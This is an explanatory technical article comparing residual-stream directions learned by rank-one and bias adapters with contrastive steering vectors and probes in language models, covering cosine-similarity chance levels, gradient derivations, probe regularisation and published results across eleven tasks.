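# Do trained rank-one and bias adapters find the same directions as contrastive steering vectors and probes?

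## The directions being compared and how similarity is measured

A language model turns each piece of text (a token) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before predicting the next token. Adding a fixed vector to the activations partway through can change the model's behaviour, for example by making it more cautious or more willing to refuse requests. Researchers obtain such vectors in two main ways. They can train a small add-on, called an adapter, on examples of the wanted behaviour and look at what it adds to the activations, or they can leave the model unchanged and compute a vector from its activations on contrasting examples. Both methods can produce similar behaviour, but that doesn't show that their vectors point in the same direction, so the directions have to be compared.

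In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter on one layer of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to pick the safe option in a variety of invented scenarios. No example labelled an option as safe or risky. They then recorded the vector the adapter added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these vectors lay along a single line. The ten vocabulary items that the direction at layer 22 promoted most included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering", "clarinet" and words for reduction in Chinese and Russian.

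Another way to get a caution vector is to write a few hundred questions, each with a cautious and a risky answer, run the original Gemma on both versions, and subtract the average activation on the risky answers from the average on the cautious ones. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the original model already represents the concept and that training finds this existing representation. If so, one might expect the subtraction to find it too.

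### The residual stream

The comparison takes place in the residual stream, the vector that a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) carries for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a running sum that starts with the token's embedding, a vector that depends only on the token. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token on its own. Both take a linear projection of the stream as input and add their output back to it. A vector added at layer 22 therefore stays in the sum for every later layer, unless one of those layers cancels it.

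The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. No single coordinate is special, because rotating the stream and every matrix connected to it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions rather than individual coordinates.

Steering and directional ablation are two standard ways to test what a direction does. Steering tests whether a direction is enough to produce a behaviour. It replaces the stream vector h with h + cu, where u is the direction, scaled to length one, and c sets the strength. Directional ablation tests whether the model depends on the direction by replacing h with h − (u·h)u, which removes the part of h that lies along u. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that ablating one sentiment direction removed 76%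 of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. Steering needs a control because any large enough change to h may disturb the output. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of the same length as its control.

### Directions trained to change outputs

The most common adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap substitute for retraining a whole model. It leaves a weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices:

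W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank and α is a fixed scaling constant. If W₀ turns k inputs into d outputs, then A has r rows of k numbers and B has r columns of d numbers. The training data are prompts paired with the completions the model should give, and training adjusts A and B to make those completions more probable.

With r = 1, A and B are each a single vector, and the layer's output for an input x becomes

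W₀x + α(A·x)B

The product A·x is a single number, so the adapter can only add or subtract some multiple of B, whatever the input. B is therefore the adapter's output direction. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice in GPT-3, where the full rank is 12,288. Wang and colleagues' caution adapter had rank 64, which allows 64 output directions, but it used roughly one.

B can be compared with other residual-stream directions only if the adapter is on a matrix whose output is added to the residual stream, such as the last matrix of an MLP. In that case, A multiplies the MLP's internal activations, so it has a different number of entries from B, and its cosine with a residual-stream direction is undefined.

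A bias adapter is simpler. It replaces h with h + v, where v is a trained vector that stays the same for every input. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) trained one such vector per layer and froze everything else. The model attempted each of a set of mathematics problems several times, and reinforcement learning adjusted the vectors to favour attempts that ended in the right answer. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same as training all the weights. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the vectors reached 79.9%, compared with 86.5% for training all the weights.

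The third kind, representation finetuning, edits the stream itself. As *ReFT* (2024) points out, LoRA cannot do this directly, because the residual stream has no weights to modify. The main version, LoReFT, computes

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

where W and b are learned and R is a learned matrix with perpendicular rows of length one. At rank one, R is a single direction u. The formula takes out the part of h that lies along u and puts in a learned value, which may depend on h. If the learned value is always zero, the result is exactly directional ablation. A lighter version, DiReFT, has the rank-one form h + (w₁·h + b)w₂. This is a rank-one adapter that acts on the stream, with w₂ as its output direction, and if w₁ is zero it reduces to a bias adapter. Both versions learn from prompts and completions, as LoRA does.

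### Directions computed to separate examples

Contrastive methods use different data from adapters. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) ran both families of methods on the same tasks, one of which was to make a model answer programming problems in C++. The adapters were trained on ten problems that named no language, each followed by a C++ solution. The probes were trained on 200 labelled prompts, some asking for C++ and others for Python, without solutions. An adapter is thus fitted to what the model should write, while a probe is fitted only to separate two sets of prompts.

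The mean-difference vector involves no fitting. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built theirs from two-option questions. They ran the model on each question p twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour (c⁺) and once in the letter of the other answer (c⁻). They then averaged the difference in activations a at the letter's position over a set D of such questions:

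v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻)]

The two versions share the same question, so most of what is specific to that question cancels out. But activations always separate by whether the answer was "A" or "B", so the vector will include some of that difference unless each letter stands for the behaviour about equally often. The method worked on most of the seven behaviours tested. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction or change) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector had almost no effect on that model's multiple-choice answers.

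A logistic probe is trained on activations h with yes-or-no labels. It fits a vector w so that σ(w·h) predicts the label, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe direction is w, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes. The fitting doesn't depend on what the model does next, so a probe can pick up any difference that predicts the label, including one that doesn't affect the output.

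The Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) extracts a direction from a classifier that need not be linear. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used it with as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. It scores a new activation by its similarity to the training activations, using the kernel

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

where L is a constant and M determines which directions count most towards the distance between x and z. The procedure goes as follows:

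1. Set M to the identity matrix, so that all directions count equally, and fit the classifier by kernel ridge regression.
2. At each training activation, compute the gradient g of the classifier's score, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise the score fastest.
3. Replace M with the average of the matrices ggᵀ, refit, and repeat for a few rounds.

The probe direction is the top eigenvector of the final M, the direction to which the score is most sensitive on average. If the classifier were purely linear, every gradient would equal the same vector w, and the method would return w. An RFM direction can differ from a linear probe's to the extent that the boundary between the classes curves.

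### Directions fitted to reconstruct activations

A sparse autoencoder is trained on many activations from ordinary text, without labels or completions. It learns thousands of directions u₁, u₂, … and approximates each activation as a constant plus a weighted sum f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + …, in which nearly all the weights are zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error, typically plus a penalty that pushes the weights towards zero. The vector uᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, and a separate encoder vector determines when the feature is active. The encoder vector is like A in a rank-one adapter, which sets the strength, and uᵢ is like B, the vector added.

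Features can be specific enough to steer a model with. Beaglehole and colleagues cite Anthropic's model Claude, which kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified the feature for it. They note that it is hard to find the feature for a concept chosen in advance, since the training did not target particular concepts.

### Cosine similarity and its chance level

The usual measure of agreement between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them:

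cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (‖u‖‖v‖)

Cosine similarity ignores length, so two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1 even if one is much longer. The cosine is 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that u lies along the first axis, the cosine between u and a random unit vector v is v's first coordinate. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, and v is equally likely to point in any direction, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. When d is large, its distribution is close to normal, so its average absolute value is about 0.8/√d. For d = 4,096, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation is about 0.016 and the average absolute value is about 0.012.

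A cosine of 0.1 in that model is more than six standard deviations from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The overlap is still small. The vectors are about 84 degrees apart, and the shared component accounts for 1% of each vector's squared length.

Tigges and colleagues found strong agreement between sentiment directions in the first layer of GPT-2 small (d = 768), using template film reviews. Their mean-difference and logistic directions had a cosine of 0.99. They also trained another direction so that swapping the component along it between a positive and a negative review would flip the model's sentiment prediction. This direction had a cosine of 0.87 with each of the other two. A random vector had cosines between 0.005 and 0.024 with the directions from all the methods they tried, about what chance predicts. Training and contrast found nearly the same direction here, but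 one-word differences in the first layer of a small model are a very easy case.

The 1/√d figure probably understates chance similarity because it assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings in large models are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. If two random vectors lie within the same 400 dimensions, the standard deviation of their cosine is 0.05, however wide the residual stream is. Cosines between vectors for unrelated behaviours are a stricter baseline than cosines between random vectors. Searching a large autoencoder dictionary for the best match also raises the chance level.

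### Signs, layers and positions

Papers on rank-one adapters often report the absolute value of the cosine, as Hsu and colleagues do, because flipping the signs of both A and B leaves their product, and so the model, unchanged. In the standard set-up, A starts out random and B starts at zero, so B's final sign depends on A's starting values. A cosine of −0.6 between B and a caution vector could therefore describe the same adapter as a cosine of +0.6. Checking whether A·x is mostly positive or negative on the relevant inputs gives a meaningful sign, provided A·x doesn't vary too much. Bias adapters don't have this problem, because v and −v push in opposite directions. Averages of absolute cosines need to be compared with their chance level, which is 0.8/√d rather than zero.

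Two directions are also comparable only if they come from the same layer. Each layer adds to the residual stream, and later layers process it with different weights, so the direction that represents caution at layer 10 may mean little at layer 22. The point within the layer matters too. Hsu and colleagues put LoRA on the MLP's last matrix and ReFT immediately after the block, so in the Llama and Qwen models they used, both output directions enter the stream at the same place. In Gemma 3, a normalisation step comes between the MLP's output and the stream. Wang and colleagues added their directly trained vectors before that step, which rescales each coordinate by its own learned factor, so the direction that reaches the stream is not quite the one they trained.

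Researchers also have to choose a token position. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* specifies the positions for extracting and adding a vector separately, but its main experiments use the position just before the answer for both. Panickssery and colleagues extracted their vectors at the answer letter, where the model has already seen the chosen option. For the cautious Gemma, a fair test would compare the adapter's contribution after the normalisation step at layer 22 with a mean difference from the residual stream at the end of that layer, at the same token. Even then the two could differ, because a direction that changes outputs well need not be the one that best separates examples.

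## Why training and contrast need not find the same direction

Researchers add both trained bias adapters and mean-difference vectors to the residual stream, but calculate them differently. Training uses the derivatives of a loss on the model's output, while contrast uses only the activations. Writing out both calculations shows when they give the same direction.

### What training computes

Suppose a bias adapter adds a vector v at one layer. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of the wanted completions, where p is the probability the model gives to each correct token. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation h at one token, so that each entry of g is the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate of h increases. Because the adapter adds the same v at every token, the gradient for v is proportional to the average of all these gradients, ḡ. Training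 starts from v = 0 and moves against the gradient, so with step size η the first step gives

v = −ηḡ

This is the direction in which a small shift, the same at every token, lowers the loss fastest.

Some tokens count for much more than others. The model's last layer computes a score, or logit, for every item in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. If J is the matrix of derivatives of these logits with respect to h, the loss on the next token contributes

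g = Jᵀ(q − y)

where q lists the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct token and 0 everywhere else. Where the model is already almost certain of the correct token, q − y is close to zero and the token adds almost nothing. If the adapter is meant to make a model answer in C++, the tokens that the model would otherwise have written in Python dominate the first step. A mean difference gives every example the same weight.

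The direction can turn after the first step, because ḡ changes as v grows. It also depends on the optimiser. Adam, which most adapter training uses, divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's size. On the first step, this makes every coordinate equally large and preserves only its sign. If the coordinates of ḡ follow a normal distribution, the resulting vector has a cosine of about 0.8 with −ḡ, the direction of the first step under plain gradient descent.

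A rank-one adapter adds α(A·x)B to the layer's output. At one token, the gradient for B is α(A·x)g and the gradient for A is α(B·g)x. B starts at zero, so the gradient for A is zero too, and only B moves:

B = −ηα × the average of (A·x)g

If A·x is the same at every token, B starts along the same line as the bias adapter. Otherwise, B's starting direction weights each token's −g by A·x, and a negative A·x flips its sign. Suppose −g is (1, 0) on half of the tokens and (0, 1) on the other half. A bias adapter then starts along (1, 1). If A·x is 1 on the first half and 3 on the second, B starts along (1, 3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the bias adapter's direction. If A·x is 1 and −1 instead, B starts along (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the bias adapter's direction. The rank-one adapter still lowers the loss on both halves, because its output, B times A·x, points along (1,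 −1) on the first half and (−1, 1) on the second.

Since A starts with random values, two runs on the same data can start in different directions. From the second step on, A moves too. Its update adds inputs for which B·g is negative, where adding B lowers the loss, so the adapter gradually learns which inputs to apply B to.

The place where the vector enters the model also affects its gradient. BitFit, an older method, trains bias terms inside a model's layers. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, give a lemma that compares such a bias with a vector added to the residual stream. If training adds cw to the stream, with c fixed, the gradient for w is cg. Now put a bias b inside the block, so that the stream leaving the block is

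h = h₀ + f(Wh₀ + b)

where h₀ is the stream entering the block and f is whatever the block does after the bias. The gradient for b is J_fᵀg, where J_f is the matrix of derivatives of f. (The printed formula has an extra factor Wᵀ, but the chain rule does not produce it, since b enters after W has acted.) Unless J_f is a multiple of the identity, the two gradients generally point in different directions.

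When nothing follows the bias inside the block, J_f is the identity and the difference disappears. This is the case for a bias on the MLP's last matrix in Llama and Qwen models. In Gemma 3, a normalisation layer follows the MLP, and its learned factors scale both the gradient that reaches the bias and the bias's effect on the stream. Suppose these factors multiply two coordinates by 1 and 3, and ignore the layer's effect on overall length. A gradient of (1, 1) in the stream becomes (1, 3) at the bias. A training step along (1, 3) then moves the stream along (1, 9), which has a cosine of 0.78 with the original gradient.

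Training can also use contrasting examples without producing a mean difference. Wu and colleagues' method uses pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with a given concept and one without. The loss favours the response with the concept when the model runs with the vector added, and the ordinary response when it runs with the component along the vector removed. The updates combine gradients from the two responses, but these gradients are still derivatives of output probabilities.

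### What contrast computes

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean-difference vector, written Δμ, is the best single vector for turning one set of activations into the other. Over pairs of activations h₊ and h₋, it minimises the average of

‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

The derivative of this objective is zero exactly when v equals the average of h₊ − h₋. The objective does not include the model's output, so it weights a difference that later layers never use as much as one that determines the answer.

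The theorem therefore can't show that the mean difference steers best, which has to be tested by experiment. Im and Li steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model towards seven behaviours. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference beat a classifier's direction for all seven behaviours. For refusal, the average probability of the correct answer was 87.5% with the mean difference and 79.2% with the classifier's direction. When GPT-4 scored answers to open-ended questions, each method won on three behaviours and they tied on refusal.

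Im and Li show that a logistic probe's first gradient step points exactly along the mean difference, Δμ, when there are equal numbers of positive and negative examples and the weights start at zero. Later steps weight each example by the probe's current error on it, so examples it already classifies well count for less and the direction can drift away from Δμ. With fewer examples than dimensions, the classes are usually separable, and a probe with almost no penalty on its weights tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between them.

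Linear discriminant analysis gives a formula for the endpoint in a simpler case. Suppose the activations in each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much they vary in each direction within a class. The direction that separates the classes best is then

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

The inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot and more to those in which they vary little. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) calls the mean difference a mass-mean probe both with and without the inverse covariance. It omits the inverse covariance by default and includes it only when the covariance of the data to be classified is known. These probes classified statements as true or false about as accurately as logistic regression, and their directions influenced the model's output more.

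A good probe may put weight on a coordinate that carries no information about the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour raises coordinate 1 by one unit, and coordinates 1 and 2 share the same random noise. The mean difference is (1, 0), but the best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting coordinate 2 removes the noise. Adding (1, −1) to the activations would also change coordinate 2, which the behaviour does not affect. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they decode brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* multiplies the decoder's weights by the covariance of the data before interpreting them. This correction turns w = Σ⁻¹Δμ back into the mean difference, Δμ.

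### A two-dimensional example

Consider a layer with two dimensions, where the mean difference is (3, 0.3). Let the output gradient, the direction in which the behaviour rises fastest, be (0.1, 1). Plain gradient descent on a bias adapter starts along this direction. The cosine between the two vectors is

(3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1) / (3.015 × 1.005) = 0.20

A step of length one along the gradient raises the behaviour by about 1.0, and the same step along the mean difference raises it by 0.2. Steering with a mean-difference vector five times as long could make up for this, and no one could tell from the resulting behaviour that the direction was so far from the gradient.

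Now let the variances within each class be 9 and 0.09, with no correlation between the coordinates. The discriminant probe is (3/9, 0.3/0.09) = (0.33, 3.33), which is parallel to the output gradient. The class means differ by one standard deviation in each coordinate (3 and 0.3), so both coordinates are equally informative, although the mean difference lies almost entirely along coordinate 1. The probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the mean difference.

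The probe matches the gradient here only because of the numbers chosen. If the variances were equal, the probe would be parallel to the mean difference instead. If the later layers had an output gradient of (1, −0.1), the mean difference would be nearly ideal for steering, while a small step along the probe would not change the output.

| Variances | Output gradient | Cosine of mean difference with gradient | Cosine of probe with gradient |
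|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 0.09 | (0.1, 1) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Equal | (0.1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 9 and 0.09 | (1, −0.1) | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The activations have the same distribution in the top and bottom rows of the table. These two cases cannot be distinguished by analyzing activations alone, because the difference is in the later layers.

### Between the probe and the mean difference

Real probes usually include a penalty on large weights, and the penalty moves them towards the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, study the whole range with the formula

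w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives something close to the discriminant probe and a very large one gives the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example, setting λ to the average of the two variances brings the probe to a cosine of 0.98 with the mean difference and 0.37 with the gradient. Two probes trained on the same data can thus differ a great deal because of a setting that papers may mention only in passing.

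Sadeghi and Becker tested directions along this range for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared steering effects at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The best probes had λ close to the average variance, but the directions that steered best were much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, steering along the direction with λ at the average variance had only 21–64% of the effect of steering along the mean difference. These models don't resemble the case in which the probe and the output gradient have the same direction.

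For sentiment in Llama and Qwen, something perpendicular to the mean difference (Δμ) also steered the model. If only the part of a vector along Δμ affected the behaviour, the vector's cosine with Δμ and the steering strength allowed would predict how well it steers. This prediction closely followed the shape of the measured curves, but in these two cases some intermediate directions steered better than predicted, with up to 1.5 times the effect of Δμ. With the same texts for probing and steering, the advantage disappeared in Llama and shrank in Qwen. None of these directions came from training on outputs, so the experiment doesn't show how close a trained vector would be to Δμ.

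A comparison that includes such a direction comes from Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They predicted people's birth years from activations in Llama-2-7B using linear regression, which fits a number rather than a yes-or-no label. If the activations are split into uncorrelated components, the weight on each component is

c / (s² + λ/n)

where c is the component's covariance with the birth year, s² is its variance, λ is the penalty and n is the number of examples. Even a component that has nothing to do with birth years shows a small covariance by chance. Without a penalty, dividing by a tiny variance turns it into a large weight.

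Emneby and colleagues trained their direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of such methods on linguistic tasks, describes as learning the direction that most raises the output probability of a counterfactual label. They replaced one person's component along a candidate direction with another person's, and trained the direction so that the predicted decade of birth would match the second person's. The unpenalised probe lay 84.7 degrees from this trained direction, and swapping along it left the squared error at 13.7. The best penalised probe lay 26.3 degrees away and cut the error to 7.1, compared with 6.4 for the trained direction.

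The researchers chose the penalty by its success in these swaps, which favours agreement with the trained direction. Still, each candidate probe was fitted only to activations and birth years, so this choice could yield a direction close to the trained one only if a candidate was already close. In a small transformer where they could list every possible input, the unpenalised probe again had almost no effect on the output. There was no sampling, so chance covariance can't explain that result. A probe can also put its weight on a real regularity that the model doesn't use.

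### Linear functions and displacements

Probes and steering vectors are also different kinds of object. A steering vector v is a displacement that moves an activation from h to h + v, while a probe w is a linear function that maps h to the number w·h. Both have as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions, which makes it possible to calculate the cosine between them. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that this comparison assumes a particular geometry, and that papers seldom state the assumption.

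Displacements and probes transform differently when the coordinates change. Let the new activations be h′ = Ch + t, where C is an invertible matrix and t is a fixed shift. A displacement v becomes v′ = Cv, since the shift cancels. For a probe w to give the same scores as before, up to a constant, it must become w′ = (C⁻¹)ᵀw. Then w′·v′ = w·v, so the amount by which adding v changes the probe's score, w·v, doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

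The cosine between w and v is less stable under changes of coordinates. Rotations, reflections, shifts and scaling all coordinates by the same factor preserve it, but shears and scaling coordinates by different factors generally change it. Yao and colleagues prove that the only rule for turning probes into displacements that works under every invertible change of coordinates is the trivial one that sends every probe to zero. Turning a probe into a nonzero displacement therefore requires first choosing how to measure lengths and angles.

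The two-dimensional example is an extreme case. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation (3 and 0.3) changes the mean difference from (3, 0.3) to (1, 1) and the probe from (0.1, 1) to (0.3, 0.3). Their cosine rises from 0.20 to 1, although the probe gives the same scores and the steering vector causes the same changes.

An output gradient is also a linear function, since its product with a small displacement gives the resulting change in behaviour. Gradient descent nevertheless uses it as a displacement, so the direction of its steps depends on the choice of coordinates. In the rescaled coordinates, the output gradient is (0.3, 0.3) and training would start along the mean difference. Training and contrast therefore disagree in this example only because of the units in which training measures step size. Adam's direction depends on how the coordinates are rotated as well as on their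 units, because Adam keeps only the signs of the gradient's coordinates.

A cosine in the residual stream of a given model is still a well-defined number, because the architecture limits which changes of coordinates leave the model's behaviour the same. Current transformers normalise the length of the stream before each layer reads it, which rules out most rescalings of individual coordinates. Inside an attention layer without rotary position encoding, one can transform the query vectors by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the key vectors, so Yao and colleagues conclude that angles there aren't properties of the function the model computes. That transformation doesn't change the residual stream. It is a separate assumption that ordinary angles are the right measure of similarity between concepts.

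The distinction matters in practice when researchers transfer directions between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of their three models on neutral text. They moved steering vectors with the source-to-target map, and probes with the transpose of the target-to-source map. Each kind of direction transferred well only under its own rule. Under these rules, transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probes, and transferred mean differences had 44–93% of the steering effect of the target's own.

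### Many directions with the same effect

So far the example has assumed that training follows the output gradient. But a training objective often specifies only a result, and many vectors can produce it. Suppose the output gradient is (0.1, 1) and the goal is to raise the behaviour by 1. The perpendicular vectors (0, 1) and (10, 0) both do so, as does (5, 0.5), which lies along the mean difference. In higher dimensions, a hundred mutually perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient. If the model responds linearly, each has the same effect as a vector along the gradient that is one-tenth as long.

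The training procedure determines which of these vectors is reached. Plain gradient descent from zero can only move along (0.1, 1) in this example, so it stops at about (0.10, 0.99), the shortest solution. Adam moves both coordinates equally and stops at (0.91, 0.91). A vector that starts at a random value keeps the part of that value that doesn't affect the loss. Real models are also nonlinear, so runs that start differently may settle on different solutions.

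Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, put the argument in general form. A small steering vector v changes the logits by approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the steered activations. If Jz = 0 for some vector z, then adding any multiple of z to v leaves that change the same, to the same approximation. When z is perpendicular to v and three times as long, the cosine between v and v + z is 0.32. We could not determine from behaviour alone which of the two was the real direction of a concept.

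The algebra is sound, but it applies only if some directions have no effect on the output, and the evidence that language models have many such directions is weak. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated how many there are from how activations varied over 200 prompts. In any model, 200 activations can vary in at most 199 independent directions, and a direction in which they don't vary may still affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check their estimate against J.

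Their behavioural tests used five traits, such as formality and sentiment, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the trait scores by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average. The random vectors had length one, and the researchers did not describe rescaling the steering vectors, so the random vectors may have been short by comparison. When the researchers added perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector, the logits shifted 0.54 to 1.05 times as much as they had under steering, so these vectors clearly affected the output, even if the effect had little to do with the trait.

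The paper treats these shifts as small because replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits further. But replacing a vector with an unrelated one of equal length is about √2 times as large a change as adding the unrelated one to it. That alone would make the shift from adding about 0.71 times the shift from replacing, and the ratios in Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73. The lower ratios in Llama, 0.47 to 0.68, still give some support to the claim that perpendicular vectors matter less in that model.

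Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared mean differences with the direction of greatest variance across the same prompts. The two had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet their trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Two vectors would also score similarly if neither moved the trait much, so each needs a comparison with the unsteered model as well as with the other. In Im and Li's multiple-choice tests, by contrast, directions of greatest variance steered worse than the mean difference on all seven behaviours.

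A milder version of the argument holds even if every direction has some effect, as long as later layers respond to several of them in nearly the same way. The loss would then be nearly the same for each, so training could settle on one while contrast finds another, and both would work through the same mechanism. If so, the changes they cause in later layers should be more alike than the vectors themselves, which researchers can measure directly.

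## Rank-one adapters compared with probe directions on eleven tasks

Hsu and colleagues compared the directions that rank-one adapters learn with the directions that probes find, on 11 tasks in three Llama models (1, 8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-7B. For every task and model, they fitted an RFM probe at each block, using 50 to 200 labelled prompts. They also trained two rank-one adapters, one with LoRA and one with DiReFT (the lighter version of ReFT), on ten prompts with completions.

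Most of the tasks have two prompt templates, one with an instruction to produce the target behaviour and one with no such instruction or a different one. In GSM8K, the arithmetic task, the first instruction is to think step by step and the second is to give only the final answer. The probe learns to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The adapters train on the second kind followed by step-by-step solutions, so they learn to make the model reason at length even when it is instructed not to. In the two safety tasks, JailbreakBench and ToxicChat, the probe separates harmful or toxic requests from harmless ones.

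### Cosines between the directions

At each block, Hsu and colleagues calculated the absolute cosine between each pair of directions, then averaged over the blocks. The table gives the range of these averages across the four models.

| Task | Target behaviour | RFM–LoRA | RFM–ReFT | LoRA–ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Following instructions without a chat template | 0.01–0.03 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.01–0.04 |
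| Grandiloquent | Ornate vocabulary | 0.04–0.05 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.10–0.14 |
| GSM8K | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.01–0.02 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.08–0.11 |
| IMDb | Rewriting negative film reviews as positive | 0.03–0.04 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.09–0.11 |
| JailbreakBench | Complying with harmful requests | 0.01–0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09–0.13 |
| LeetCode | Programming in C++ | 0.02–0.04 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.06–0.07 |
| MMLU | Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | 0.01–0.03 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.03–0.04 |
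| MNMT | Translation into Chinese and French | 0.01–0.03 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.04–0.10 |
| Repetition | Answering without repetition | 0.01–0.02 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.03–0.09 |
| TLDR | Short first-person summaries | 0.01–0.02 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.03–0.10 |
| ToxicChat | Refusing toxic requests | 0.02 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.03–0.19 |

The chance level, 0.8/√d, depends on the model's width, d. The next table compares it with the average cosine over all 11 tasks, calculated from the rounded figures.

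| Model | Width | Chance | RFM–LoRA | RFM–ReFT | LoRA–ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.013 | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0.093 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.012 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.073 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8,192 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.059 |

The probe and LoRA directions overlap about twice as much as random vectors would. The overlap between the probe and ReFT directions is close to chance except in the 70B model. The LoRA and ReFT directions overlap five to seven times as much as random vectors would.

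Individual tasks are harder to judge because the average cosine for random directions also varies. With one independent random pair per block, that average would stay below 0.024 in the 1B model, 0.017 in Qwen, 0.016 in the 8B model and 0.010 in the 70B model about 97% of the time. The published cosines are given to two decimals, so 0.03 is above the limit in every model, but 0.02 is clearly above it only in the 70B model. By this standard, the cosine between RFM and LoRA exceeds chance in 19 of the 44 combinations of task and model, and the cosine between RFM and ReFT does so in 5. The cosine between LoRA and ReFT exceeds chance in 43, all except Alpaca in the 70B model. RFM and LoRA overlap more than chance in all four models only on Grandiloquent and IMDb.

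The largest cosine with the probe is 0.05, which means that the two directions are 87 degrees apart and share 0.25% of their squared length. Even this overlap may not reflect a shared concept, because chance alone would give an average cosine of 0.04 if both directions lay within the same 400 dimensions of the stream. Comparing the probe for one task with the adapter for another would show how much of the overlap is specific to the task.

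LoRA and ReFT have a low cosine with each other even though they learned from the same ten examples with the same loss. This suggests that training does not reliably lead to one direction, which complicates the comparison with the probe. If each trained direction is a mixture of a common part and unrelated noise, their average cosine of 0.09 in Qwen means that each has a cosine of about 0.3 with the common part (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). A probe that had found exactly that common part would also have a cosine of about 0.3 with each adapter. The measured values are 0.02 and 0.01, so noise in training explains only some of the disagreement with the probe. The common part could still include quirks of the ten examples.

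### Training conditions and unequal effects

Hsu and colleagues trained the adapters on only ten examples, for at most eight updates, each using all ten. They took the directions from the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, but LoRA and ReFT were more closely aligned at the final checkpoint, so the directions were probably still changing at the selected one. Training on 100 examples raised LoRA's average accuracy in Qwen from 71.7% to 87.7%, but the published cosines are for the adapters trained on ten.

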